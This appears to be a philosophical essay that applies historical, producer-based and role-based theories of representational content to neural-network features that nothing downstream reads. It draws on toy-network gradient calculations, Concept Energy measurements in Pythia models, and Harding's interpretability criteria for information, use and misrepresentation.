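Millikan's defence of historical functions is mostly about things that can't do what they are for. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, and a can opener that won't open a can is still a can opener. The philosopher Robert Cummins had defined an item's function as what it contributes to the capacities of a larger system, so the item must be able to make that contribution. Millikan objects that this leaves out defective items. Their resemblance to working items isn't enough to include them, since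 driftwood can resemble an oar without being a defective oar. In her view, the standard for hearts applies to a broken heart because it descends from hearts that pumped.

The comparison with t is inexact because the upstream part of the network still writes t and only its reader is missing. A closer comparison is a beaver living alone on a lake. It slaps the water when a wolf appears, but no other beaver is there to dive. On Millikan's theory, the splash still means danger, because danger is the condition that splashes had to correspond to when ancestral beavers responded to them. Word2Vec's published vectors may be a common example from machine learning. If the neighbour vectors were their readers, the published vectors keep their content after people discard the neighbour vectors.

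This conclusion would matter for a truth probe if pre-training had produced a direction that the model used and fine-tuning had then caused the model to stop using it. The direction would still represent what it did before, and that representation could be false.

It is less clear that t means "news". Its reader raised the score for plural verbs, which helped because plural verbs were more common in the news articles. So the condition that explains the success seems to be "plural verbs are common here", and genre is relevant only because it correlated with that in the training text. Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a similar case. He imagined creatures called kimu, some of which evolve a state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, which keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley. Pietroski thinks the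 state means "red", but on Millikan's theory it concerns the absence of predators, because that explains why the state survived. People who share his intuition will want t to mean "news", while others will conclude that a probe's label can be wrong about a feature even when it predicts that feature perfectly.

Suppose t has a second reader, z, which uses it to determine when to end a sentence. On this theory, t's content clearly depends on what z does with it rather than on t's label. Ending the sentence succeeded when sentences of that kind were short, so t is about sentence length. If a reader uses t only after collective nouns such as "team", t presumably keeps its content after "the keys" too, even though the reader doesn't use it there, just as a beaver's splash keeps its content when no other beaver hears it. A probe attached after training played no part in selecting t, so it can't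 give t a function of this kind. Whether deployment can create new functions is a further question.

### How long content outlasts its reader

The historical theory is hard to accept if it sets no limit on how long ago the selection took place. Emus descend from birds that flew, but nobody thinks an emu's wings are still for flying. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, objects that Millikan's definition doesn't distinguish vestiges like these from parts that still have their functions. He attributes this to her interest in meaning rather than biology, but a theory of meaning faces the same problem. If vervets kept giving the eagle call for a million years after they had all stopped looking up in response, it would be strange to insist that each call still meant "eagle".

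"Modern history" theories count only recent selection. For Peter Godfrey-Smith, a part has the function of doing F only if it exists now partly because earlier copies did F and were successful under selection in the recent past. One of his reasons is that a part's original use is often obscure or different from its present use. Bones, for example, may have begun as stores of phosphate. Griffiths measures recency by how long a useless trait would take to start degenerating, given the mutation rate and population size. A trait keeps its function only if selection for that function explains its presence over the most recent period of that length.

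On either version, t should eventually lose its content if training continues after the reader has gone. There is even a rough counterpart to Griffiths's period. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, both fairly typical, a weight that nothing else supports shrinks by 0.003 percent per step and halves in about

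ln 2 / 0.00003 ≈ 23,000 steps

If the weights that write t are still at full strength long after that, something other than their earlier usefulness in predicting verbs must be maintaining them, perhaps another feature that depends on the same weights.

The modern-history theories disagree, however, about a network whose weights are frozen, as they usually are in use. Such a network has had no selection since its last training step. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, if "recent" is measured in calendar time or words processed, p eventually loses its function along with t, even though the network uses p for every verb. On Griffiths's definition, both keep their functions. Frozen weights produce no variants, so a useless feature would not degenerate however long the network was used. The latest period in which one would have degenerated therefore still includes part of training.

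Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, makes the corresponding objection in biology. A trait can be vital even if there has been no recent variation for selection to act on. Selection may also have kept a trait for some effect other than its supposed function. For example, mutant birds with feathers that are worse for flying might die of cold before they ever try to fly. If functions required recent selection, biologists could hardly ever be sure that a heart is for pumping, because they rarely have the data to rule out such cases.

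Schwartz proposes to separate the two requirements. A trait has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, however long ago, and if it has recently contributed to survival and reproduction by doing F. Applied to networks with frozen weights, this gives the most sensible results. The network still uses p, so p keeps its function, while t loses its function once its reader has been gone for longer than "recently" allows. But the proposal loses much of the appeal of the comparison with the diseased heart. A feature would keep its content for only a while after losing its reader, and the theory gives no way to decide whether that means an hour or a year.

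There may be no exact answer, since the line between a part that has lost its function and one that hasn't is vague for emus too. The vagueness is a bigger problem for content, because if it is indeterminate whether t still has a content, it is also indeterminate whether t = +1 for a short story is a mistake.

### Further training, pruning and copies

Further training can also give t a new reader. Suppose the network later learns to use t to choose between "said" and "whispered". On Millikan's theory, t has a new function as well as the old one, while on a modern-history theory it has only the new one once enough time has passed. Griffiths cites Darwin on a similar change in the baring of teeth, which began in some primates as preparation for an attack, later came to express anger too, and in humans only expresses anger.

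Pruning, which shrinks a network by removing some of its weights, can leave a feature without a reader. If an engineer deletes all weights smaller than 1, the 0.5 goes and the 2 stays. Whether pruning can also create functions depends on how the engineer chooses what to keep. Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some things last longer than others because of what they do; they need not be copied. If the engineer tests each weight and keeps those whose removal would increase the loss, this counts as selection on Garson's view, and it favours the weights that write p over those that write t. If the engineer keeps the largest weights, the ones that write t may survive, but because of their size rather than what they do.

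Copying a file of weights is a simpler case, because Millikan's definition covers copies of copies. If a thousand servers run the same weights, their networks all have the same functions, and a feature t that lost its reader before the copying keeps its old content in every one. Someone who thinks functions depend on recent selection would object that the engineer copied the whole file for what the network could still do, and t contributed nothing to that.

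Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an old one, the teacher. It doesn't copy internal states, so the student doesn't inherit t. If the teacher's score is still y = 2p + 0.5t, its outputs vary slightly with genre, which pushes the student to develop a direction like t and a reader for it. That direction gets its content from the student's training. If the teacher's score is already y = 2p, the outputs contain no sign of genre. If the student has a genre direction anyway, nothing has ever read it, even if the teacher's genre direction was useful for a long time.

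### Swampman and the lucky network

The best-known objection to historical theories of content is Donald Davidson's Swampman. In this thought experiment, particles collide by coincidence and form an exact physical replica of Davidson, which talks just as he does. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and hasn't learned anything, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that its states have no functions and that it has no beliefs, which many people find very hard to accept.

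Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a counterpart they call Swamp LLM, a randomly initialised network whose weights all happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that its states have no content, because without a history there is no principled way to count some of its outputs as successes and others as failures. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to give it functions. They also consider a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as a fine-tuned one. Its states have whatever content pre-training can supply, but lack the content that fine-tuning gave the matching states in the other model.

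Millikan anticipated the objection and compares accidental doubles to fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for it, and likewise the double's heart only looks as if it has a purpose. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, like the theory that water is H₂O, and not as an account of how people use the word "function". Swampman's parts can't be defective, she argues, because they aren't supposed to do anything. In the real world, nothing so complex has ever appeared without the right kind of history, so present structure is a reliable sign of function even though it isn't what gives a part its function.

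Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts. He argues that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several objections to this reply, including some critics' claim that there are actual cases like Swampman's.

Neural networks may supply real cases of identical structures with different histories. Chance will never produce a language model, since the odds are about 1 in 2^16,000,000 even for a network with only a million 16-bit weights. But anyone with a laptop could make the never-read and no-longer-read versions of the two-number network, with identical weights, in an afternoon. On Millikan's theory, t has content only in the no-longer-read version. Papineau can't dismiss this pair as a mere possibility, and Millikan can't treat present structure as a sign of history,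 because the two networks have the same structure.

A defender can accept the result. Of two identical pieces of paper, one can be a banknote and the other a forgery, and people who trade in banknotes have good reason to care which is which. It is harder to say why anyone should care about the difference between the two networks, since they will behave identically on every input from now on. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of the theory that avoids the problem. On this version, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can still understand them well as optimised to match the world, much as we explain a grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. But that explanation depends on what the thoughts are useful for now, and t has no use in either network.

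If the historical theory is correct, studying the finished weights cannot show whether an unread feature has content. A researcher would also need versions of the network saved during training, to find out whether removing t would ever have made a difference.

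## Whether training selects a feature that nothing reads

Some teleosemantic theories start from the producer instead of the reader, and these look more promising for features that nothing has ever read. In the two-number network, the upstream part responds to genre whether or not anything reads t, so perhaps responding to genre is its function.

### What a toad's visual system responds to

The philosopher Karen Neander developed the best-known theory of this kind. In *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, Knoll (2015) calls it a "production semantics", in contrast to Millikan's consumer-based theory.

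Neander's central idea is the response function. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, as red might cause a visual system to enter a particular state. Responding in this way is one of the system's functions if selection favoured the system partly because it was disposed to respond that way. Mendelovici and Bourget's review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* (2019) summarises the basic rule: R represents C if a system has the function of responding to C by producing R. Neander offers this rule only for perceptual states simpler than concepts, so applying it to a language model extends the theory.

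A worm affects a toad's brain only through light and the retina, and the visual system responds to those too. Neander therefore adds that R represents the most distant cause in the chain. Selection favoured responding to the light because it was a way of responding to the worm, not the other way round.

Toads turn towards long shapes that move in the direction of their length, as worms and millipedes do. Cells called T5(2) in a visual area of the toad's brain respond to such shapes. Knoll explains that a toad will turn towards a piece of cardboard that moves like this, but would ignore a stunned millipede dragged sideways. On Millikan's theory, the cells seem to represent food. On Neander's, they represent the shape and its motion, because toads' visual systems have never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that doesn't exist. On her theory, the toad's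 state isn't false when it turns towards cardboard, but errors are still possible. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch its own limbs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

Neander's theory also implies that Pietroski's kimu represent red rather than the absence of predators. Likewise, in the network that used to read t, t would presumably represent news rather than "plural verbs are common here". So Neander's theory can support a probe's label in cases where Millikan's theory undermines it.

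It is less clear that the theory can give content to a t that nothing has ever read. The upstream part responds to genre, but that is its function only if selection favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured the frog's visual pathway because it helped frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which were often nutritious. The pathway could not have helped frogs feed if nothing had used its output. *Explaining how to perceive the new* (Hundertmark 2021) builds this condition into a revised version of the theory, which equates functions with manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. Neander's rule doesn't mention a reader, but selection for a response seems to require one.

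### Recruiting an indicator

Dretske's 1988 theory explicitly requires a reader. As Buckner describes it in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2021), an animal has internal states that indicate things about its surroundings. Learning recruits some of these states to control behaviour because of what they indicate, and this recruitment gives them the function of representing those things.

Dretske distinguishes between the triggering cause of behaviour and its structuring cause. When the network reads t, the triggering cause of a higher score for the plural verb is that t = +1 for this passage. The structuring cause is that t was a good guide to plural verbs in the training text, which explains why t has that effect. Content belongs to the structuring cause, so it can help explain behaviour. A t that nothing has ever read doesn't trigger anything, and learning never recruited it, so on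 this theory it indicates genre without representing it.

Buckner objects that recruitment leaves content indeterminate. A state that makes a bird peck may indicate a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark speck, all to different degrees. Learning responds only to how well each correlates with reward. Dretske could require perfect correlation during learning, but few real states would qualify, because animals make mistakes while they learn. Once t has a reader, it has the same problem. Training might have recruited t because it indicated news, or because it indicated the proper names and dates common in news articles.

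### The gradient for an unread feature

The two theories concern different weights in the network. Neander's depends on why the upstream part produces t as it does, and Dretske's on why the downstream part came to use t. To see how training affects each, write

y = 2p + w·t

t = u·x

Here x is a list of numbers computed from the passage, such as counts of dates, proper names and past-tense verbs, and u is the list of weights that turns them into t. Let v be 1 if the next verb is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let q be the probability the network gives to a plural verb. The loss L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual verb. Its derivative with respect to the score y is just the error, q − v. By the chain rule,

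∂L/∂u = (q − v)·w·x

∂L/∂w = (q − v)·t

Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. If w = 0, the gradient for u is zero on every passage, however large the error, so gradient descent doesn't change u to make t follow genre, or to stop t from following the number of commas instead.

The gradient for w doesn't contain w, so it need not vanish. Suppose the four combinations of number and genre are equally common. With w = 0, the network gives a plural verb a probability of 0.88 after a plural subject and 0.12 after a singular one. Suppose that the first figure is right for both genres, but that plural verbs actually follow 17 percent of singular subjects in news and 7 percent in fiction, because of phrases like "the team are". The average of (q − v)·t is then

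news, singular subject: (0.12 − 0.17) × 1 = −0.05

fiction, singular subject: (0.12 − 0.07) × (−1) = −0.05

plural subjects: 0 in both genres

overall: −0.025

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step over the whole training text raises w from 0 to 0.0025. The gradient for u is then no longer zero, so training begins to improve t as well. If t is useful, then, the network tends to start reading it, after which training can change how the network produces it.

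LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, relies on the same asymmetry. It adds two consecutive weight matrices to a layer, with random numbers in the earlier one and zeros in the later one. The first training step changes only the later matrix, and after that both can change. If both started at zero, neither would ever change. Likewise, in the two-number network, u = 0 would make t zero on every passage, so the gradient for w would be zero too.

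The gradient for w averages to zero when t is uncorrelated with the network's remaining errors. This can happen because genre has no bearing on the verb, or because other features already supply what genre would add. So t can stay unread even though it carries plenty of information about genre. Random variation between training batches will move w slightly away from zero, but not consistently in either direction.

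In a large network, the loss affects the weights that write a feature only through the derivative of the loss with respect to that feature. If no later process depends on the feature, this derivative is zero on every input.

### Where the theories agree

If w was 0 throughout training, training never selected u for making t respond to genre. The upstream part therefore has no response function involving t, so t has no content on Neander's theory. It also has no content on Millikan's and Papineau's theories, because nothing has ever read it. This agreement depends on how training works, since Neander's definition allows selection for a response that nothing uses.

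Buckner's own theory also implies this. On that theory, a representation's content is whatever it tends to come into closer contact with through learning from prediction errors. When w = 0, the network's errors about verbs don't correct t, so they can't bring t closer to genre or anything else.

If t once had a reader, Neander's theory gives it content. While w was 0.5, a change in u that made t follow genre less closely would have raised the loss, and training would have reversed it. In biology, maintenance selection similarly removes harmful mutations in a trait that the whole population already has. Once w goes to zero, training no longer reverses such changes, and a supporter of Neander faces the same question as Millikan about how long the old function lasts.

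One of Neander's arguments for her theory is that cognitive science explains capacities by what systems do with information. An unread feature doesn't contribute to any capacity of the network. Knoll doubts that content adds anything even to explanations of the toad's behavior, because we can describe which shapes make the cells fire, and how the toad then moves, without saying that the cells represent anything. But this objection is only about whether content helps explain behavior, so it doesn't show that the cells lack content.

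### Auxiliary losses, weight decay and shared weights

The derivation covers only pressure that reaches u through the verb. An engineer could add a penalty of λ(t − c)²/2, where λ is a positive constant and c is +1 for news and −1 for fiction. The gradient for u becomes

∂L/∂u = (q − v)·w·x + λ(t − c)·x

The new term doesn't contain w, so training now makes t follow genre even if the network never reads it. The theories disagree most clearly in this case. On Neander's theory, t represents genre because training favoured the upstream part for responding to genre in this way. On Millikan's theory it doesn't, because t has no consumer that training shaped to work with the upstream part. The penalty depends on t, but it is a fixed formula that the engineer wrote.

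Auxiliary losses often use a small classifier that engineers train alongside the network and later discard. In that case the classifier read t during training, so t belongs with features that nothing reads any more.

Weight decay also changes u when w = 0, but it shrinks the weights at the same rate whether the feature responds to genre or to commas. It can therefore remove an unread feature without selecting features by what they respond to.

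Shared weights are a subtler exception, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text. Suppose a genre direction helps to predict the word after "team" but nothing reads it after "the". When training adjusts the weights to reduce errors after "team", it changes the weights that write the direction at both positions. On Neander's theory, the direction represents genre at both positions, just as a frog's visual state still represents a small, dark, moving thing when the frog is too full to snap.

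### By-products

Training can also produce a feature without favouring it. Suppose the upstream numbers are themselves the product of trained weights, x = V·s, where s is a list of word counts and V is a matrix. The network computes number from the same list, p = a·x. With w = 0, a training step on a passage s changes V only in ways that affect p. But t also depends on V, so its value on another passage s′ changes by

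Δt = −2η(q − v)(u·a)(s·s′)

where η is the learning rate. The term u·a measures the overlap between the weights that compute t and the weights that compute p. If they don't overlap, the step leaves t exactly as it was. If they do, t changes, but only as a side effect of a change that improved p.

Evolution favoured hearts because they pump. They also thump, but thumping isn't one of their functions. Similarly, if a network learns to count proper names to find the subject of a sentence, a genre probe may work well on it because news articles contain more names. The network's response to genre would be a by-product. Because that response made no difference to the loss, it would have no function on Hundertmark's definition either.

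Researchers sometimes compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on the same network before training. Higher accuracy after training shows that training caused the feature to appear or to become easier to decode, but not that training favoured the feature, because a probe's accuracy can also rise for by-products. Such by-products are common in large networks, which carry forward much information that their tasks don't need.

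A supporter of Neander might appeal to the part of her theory that covers states that never occurred during selection. If a system has the function of producing states whose similarities mirror the similarities among external things, a new state represents whatever occupies the matching place among those things. This could give content to a value of t between −1 and +1, for an essay that is partly news and partly fiction, provided that training had favoured the values at either end. Mendelovici and Bourget object that even these intermediate contents are indeterminate, because the mirroring may be distorted. The case for content is weaker still for a direction that nothing has ever read, because training hasn't favoured any of its values.

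### Concept Energy

The derivation depends on how much the loss changes when a feature changes, which researchers can measure in real networks. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured it in two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points in training from step 1 to step 143,000. At each point, they trained linear probes on every layer for 12 concepts. Five were statistics about how often words occur, alone or after particular words. Four were grammatical, such as part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organisation.

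Let U be the k directions that a probe uses, out of the d dimensions of the residual stream, and let g be the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the stream. Wang and colleagues define

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

CE = OE(real task) − OE(control task)

The share π is the part of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions, summed over up to eight positions in each of 1,000 sequences. Optimization Engagement (OE) compares π with k/d, the average share for k random directions in a d-dimensional space. Concept Energy (CE) is the probe's OE minus the OE of a probe trained on random labels for each word. One unit of either measure is a factor of two.

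In the two-number network, g = (q − v)(2, w), so t's share is w²/(4 + w²). This is about 6 percent when w = 0.5 and zero when w = 0.

Concept Energy was positive in 90 percent of measurements on Pythia-1B from step 64 onward, compared with 59 percent in the first 32 steps. The values were modest. In Pythia-410M, the median for part of speech after step 64 was 0.38, which means that the part-of-speech directions captured about 1.3 times as much of the gradient, relative to chance, as the control directions did.

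Wang and colleagues then compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in decodability, which they measured by selectivity. In Pythia-410M, the peak came before the rise for 11 concepts and at about the same time for one. In Pythia-1B, it came before the rise for nine, at about the same time for two and after it for one. One would expect this order if the loss has to become sensitive to a feature before training can improve that feature.

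However, the order depends heavily on the choice of the first peak, and about 45 percent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated, that point came earlier for only four concepts in each model, at about the same time for five and later for three. Two of the 12 concepts, the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, had negative selectivity throughout, so the timing of their rise in decodability means less.

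Another test, on Pythia-410M, used almost the same task as the two-number network did. The probe predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural in sentences where other nouns came between the subject and the verb. Its selectivity rose fastest around step 300 and its energy peaked around step 360, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on a separate test of agreement rose fastest around step 1,400. The loss was therefore already sensitive to these directions well before the model's grammar was improving fastest.

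### Low energy and falling energy

A concept with near-zero energy but high decodability would be a good candidate for an unread feature. The concept whose energy stayed closest to zero in Pythia-1B was a statistic measuring how much the word two places back changes a word's probability, given the word in between. But the best linear probe for it explained only about 18 percent of the variance, so it was barely decodable.

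For part of speech and for broad categories of nouns, energy peaked early and then fell while decodability held up. The network may have kept using these features, since their energy generally stayed above zero. Energy also measures a share, so it can fall when other weights grow. If w stays at 0.5 while the weight on p grows from 2 to 4, t's share falls from about 6 percent to 1.5 percent, although the network uses t exactly as before.

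A network's outputs can be misleading about whether anything still reads a feature. The predictions of Pythia-410M came closest to plain word frequencies around step 256 and then moved away from them. Yet word frequency remained highly decodable, and its energy tended to rise again later in training, which suggests that something still read it.

### Why sensitivity isn't reading

Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. One reason is that a probe's directions can include features that correlate with its label. If plural subjects are more common in news and t is noisy, a genre probe will give some weight to p. With weights of 0.3 on p and about 0.95 on t, its direction captures 9 percent of the squared gradient even when w = 0, and all of that comes from grammatical number.

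A reader may also use a direction for something other than what the probe's label describes. For example, the output z makes the loss sensitive to t, but it uses t as a measure of length. The gradient would be the same whichever label the researcher had chosen.

The loss can even be sensitive to a direction when the difference that the probe detects has no effect at all. Many transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before a component reads it. If the two-number network does this, its score is

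y = 2p / √((p² + t²)/2)

Since p and t are always +1 or −1, the square root is 1, and the score is still 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones, in both genres. But the derivatives at these values are

∂y/∂p = 1 and ∂y/∂t = −pt

A small change in t therefore affects the score as much as a small change in p, and each direction accounts for half of the squared gradient. Optimization Engagement is 0 for both. But replacing t = +1 with t = −1 never changes the verb, because the score depends only on the size of t, which is the same for news and fiction.

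A feature can have low energy and still be read. Wang and colleagues measured how the stream at each position affects the prediction at that position. If a model registered the genre in the first sentence and used attention to retrieve it a hundred words later, the measure would miss that use.

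## Content fixed by the feature's present role

Many philosophers think that a state's meaning depends on its current role in the system, whatever training selected it for. On this view, the never-read and no-longer-read versions of the two-number network can't differ in content, since the networks are now identical. But supporters disagree about which parts of a role matter, and an unread feature has only some of those parts.

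### Conceptual role semantics

In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) describes conceptual role semantics as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. Logical words are the easiest case. If a thinker readily infers "it is cold # it is wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infers either part from the whole, then "#" means "and", wherever the symbol came from. Some effects of a representation don't count toward its meaning, such as any boost happy thoughts might give the immune system.

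*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) applies the theory to language models. It argues that a model has some important pieces of the meaning of "postage stamp" once it assigns a high probability to the claim that postage stamps are put on letters so that the letters can be delivered. The paper adds that we can't determine which meanings a model has from its training data and architecture, because these may not reveal how its internal states relate to one another.

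In the two-number network, p has a full role because plural subjects raise it and it raises the odds of a plural verb. The genre direction t has causes but no effects, so its content depends on what counts as a role.

The strictest version of the theory requires effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* locates an item's content in what is done with it rather than in what accompanies it, and the network does nothing with t. This version still needs a rule for how far the effects must reach. If a component computes s = 3t and nothing depends on s, then t affects another internal state but no output. If every relation between internal states counted, t would have a role here, and a longer chain of idle components would give it a richer one, which seems wrong.

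A more generous version lets causes supply part of the content. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, allows that some concepts, such as colour concepts, may owe their content mainly to their role in perception. For a network that receives only text, genre is perhaps the closest thing to a colour. But Harman adds that even colour concepts depend partly on inference. Someone who has the concept of green can infer that a green patch isn't also red, and that a green fruit may be unripe. The network doesn't use t for any such inference. Including causes also leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, because t's response to an occasional short story is as much a part of its causal role as its response to news.

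Block also counts the effects a thought would have had if stimuli or other states had been different. In the network that reads t only after collective nouns, t has no effect after "the keys", but it would have had one if the subject had been "the team", so it can keep its content without any appeal to history. Similarly, Harman holds that the possible belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has content, despite having no obvious use, because its concepts are used elsewhere. The t that nothing has ever read has no uses elsewhere. Its weight is 0 whatever the input, so no change in stimuli or other states would give it an effect.

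### Harding's three criteria

Error is a problem for role theories generally. Block points out that people also apply "dog" to coyotes, and the word's role alone doesn't distinguish these mistakes from correct uses. Harding gets a standard of correctness by stipulating a task, consisting of a set of inputs D and a measure of how good each output is. For the two-number network, the inputs could be passages that break off before a verb, and the measure the probability the network gives to the right verb.

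Harding then proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations over D represent a property Z:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

Establishing Information requires only a successful probe, meaning one whose loss on new examples is below some threshold. Establishing Use and Misrepresentation requires interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output.

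### Probes in place of the unknown reader

The ideal way to test Use is to reduce the information about Z available to the downstream part of the network, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the downstream part decodes Z. Researchers can follow every multiplication in it, but the arithmetic isn't labelled with properties such as number or genre. Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the ways the downstream part could decode Z.

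A proxy has to predict Z successfully, and it has to be a plausible model of what the downstream part could do. Harding provisionally suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same family should do as well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the sort of probe one would want to exclude. It recovers the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations, then works out the state of the board using the rules of Othello, which it learned in its own training. Such a probe could be accurate even if Othello-GPT didn't represent the board.

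Harding distinguishes using a probe as a proxy for a reader from using it to show where in a network some information is easiest to extract. The genre probe locates the information in t perfectly, but no reader exists for it to represent.

An intervention has to work against all the successful proxies. Suppose the hidden state also contains a copy of t, called t′, and the score is y = 2p + 0.5t′. Setting t to 0 defeats a probe that reads only t and changes no output. But another linear probe can still read the genre from t′, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network ignores genre. Harding's criteria apply to the hidden state as a whole, so her question is slightly different from whether anything reads t. This network uses the hidden state's information about genre, although nothing reads t.

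### The ablate, control and correct conditions

Let h be the activation for an input, let a be an intervention that turns h into a new activation a(h), and let g(h) be the probabilities that a probe g assigns to the labels. An intervention meets the ablate condition for Z if, for every successful proxy g for Z,

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy. In other words, every proxy becomes less certain. The condition doesn't require total uncertainty, so it covers gentler changes than removing a feature altogether.

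The intervention should also leave other information alone. It meets the control condition for another property Y if, for every successful proxy g_Y for Y,

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where KL is the KL divergence between the probe's predictions before and after. An ablate intervention for Z meets the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for all other properties. Harding treats this as an ideal, since researchers can check only a finite list of properties.

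The network uses its information about Z on a given input if an ablate intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way". In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention changes these to 50 percent each, that is evidence that the model was using the subject's grammatical number. If the model instead gives 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were", its performance may be worse, but the singular verb is still the more probable one.

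To test for misrepresentation, let r be the true distribution over the labels, which usually gives one label a probability of 1. A correct intervention meets the control condition for other properties and, for every successful proxy g for Z, brings the probe's predictions closer to the truth:

KL(r ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(r ‖ g(h))

If this improves the output in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented Z. Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, they couldn't misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb.

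### The criteria applied to p and t

Suppose the number probe's log-odds for "plural" are 3p and the genre probe's log-odds for "news" are 3t. For the passage "The keys ..." in a news article, the interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Number probe's entropy | Genre probe's entropy | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 88% |
| Set p to 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 50% |
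| Set t to 0 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit | 88% |

The number direction p meets all three criteria. When p is set to 0, the network gives the two verbs equal probability, so its output gets worse in the expected way. If "cabinet" has made the upstream part set p to −1, the number probe gives "plural" a probability of only 5 percent. Changing p to +1 raises this to 95 percent and raises the probability of "are" from 12 percent to 88. So p misrepresented the subject's number.

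The genre direction t meets only the Information criterion. Setting t to 0 makes the genre probe completely uncertain but does not change the verb. If t were −1 for a news article, changing it to +1 would correct the genre probe's prediction without improving any of the model's outputs, so by Harding's test t would not have misrepresented the genre. A feature that affects no output always fails both Use and Misrepresentation, because both tests require a change in the output.

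The network that uses t to decide when to end a sentence is harder to judge. If news sentences are always long and fictional ones always short, the genre probe and the length probe use the same direction, so any intervention that disturbs one also disturbs the other. Harding says that in such cases it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. Among other things, she suggests testing inputs that separate the two properties, such as long sentences from fiction. The words "in an expected way" also favour length, because removing t changes the network's tendency to end the sentence.

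### What failing the criteria proves

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions, since different theories will specify them differently. She allows that researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) partly does this by counting any activations that meet all three criteria as a representation.

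An unread feature such as t has no content if Use is necessary. If the three criteria are only jointly sufficient, t might fail them and still have content for some other reason. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and takes no position on whether they are necessary. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. One of Yetman's examples suggests, however, that t has no content. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but Yetman denies that it represents the ink, because nobody's behaviour towards ink depends on the map.

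Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes principles of information, which base a state's content on what it correlates with upstream, from principles of use, which base it on what the state brings about downstream. Probing relies on information, and on use only when researchers check a probe's result by intervening, as they did with Othello-GPT. Causal tracing relies almost wholly on use. Researchers corrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back. A genre probe would find t, but causal tracing couldn't, because restoring t wouldn't bring back an answer.

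Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither information nor use is enough to determine content. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and use often leaves content indeterminate. His own theory relies mainly on something like information for perception and on inference for thought. If a language model's response to the genre of its input counts as perception, a theory like this could give some content to t. But Chalmers doesn't discuss unread features, and a perceptual state that can't influence any thought is unusual.

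Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect a state's content with the algorithm the system implements. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if some of its parts correspond to the algorithm's variables, and changing those parts has the same results as changing the variables. The two-number network implements the algorithm "find the number, then choose the verb". It also implements "find the number, note the genre, then choose the verb by number alone", since changing the noted genre makes no difference in either the algorithm or the network. Implementation therefore doesn't determine whether t represents genre. To rule out that t represents genre, one has to require that a representation have suitable effects as well as suitable causes, and Geiger and colleagues mention both.

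### Which inputs, and which task

Harding tests for use one input at a time, which can give strange results. In the network whose score is y = 2p + g·t, g is 1 only for collective nouns. After "the team", the network gives a plural verb a probability of 27 percent in news and 5 percent in fiction. Removing t changes both figures to 12 percent. If the original figures match the true frequencies, 73 percent of the news passages continue with a singular verb. Removing t improves the prediction on every one of these, raising the probability of a singular verb from 73 percent to 88. Yet it still makes predictions worse on average, increasing the mean loss by about 0.12 bits in news and 0.04 in fiction.

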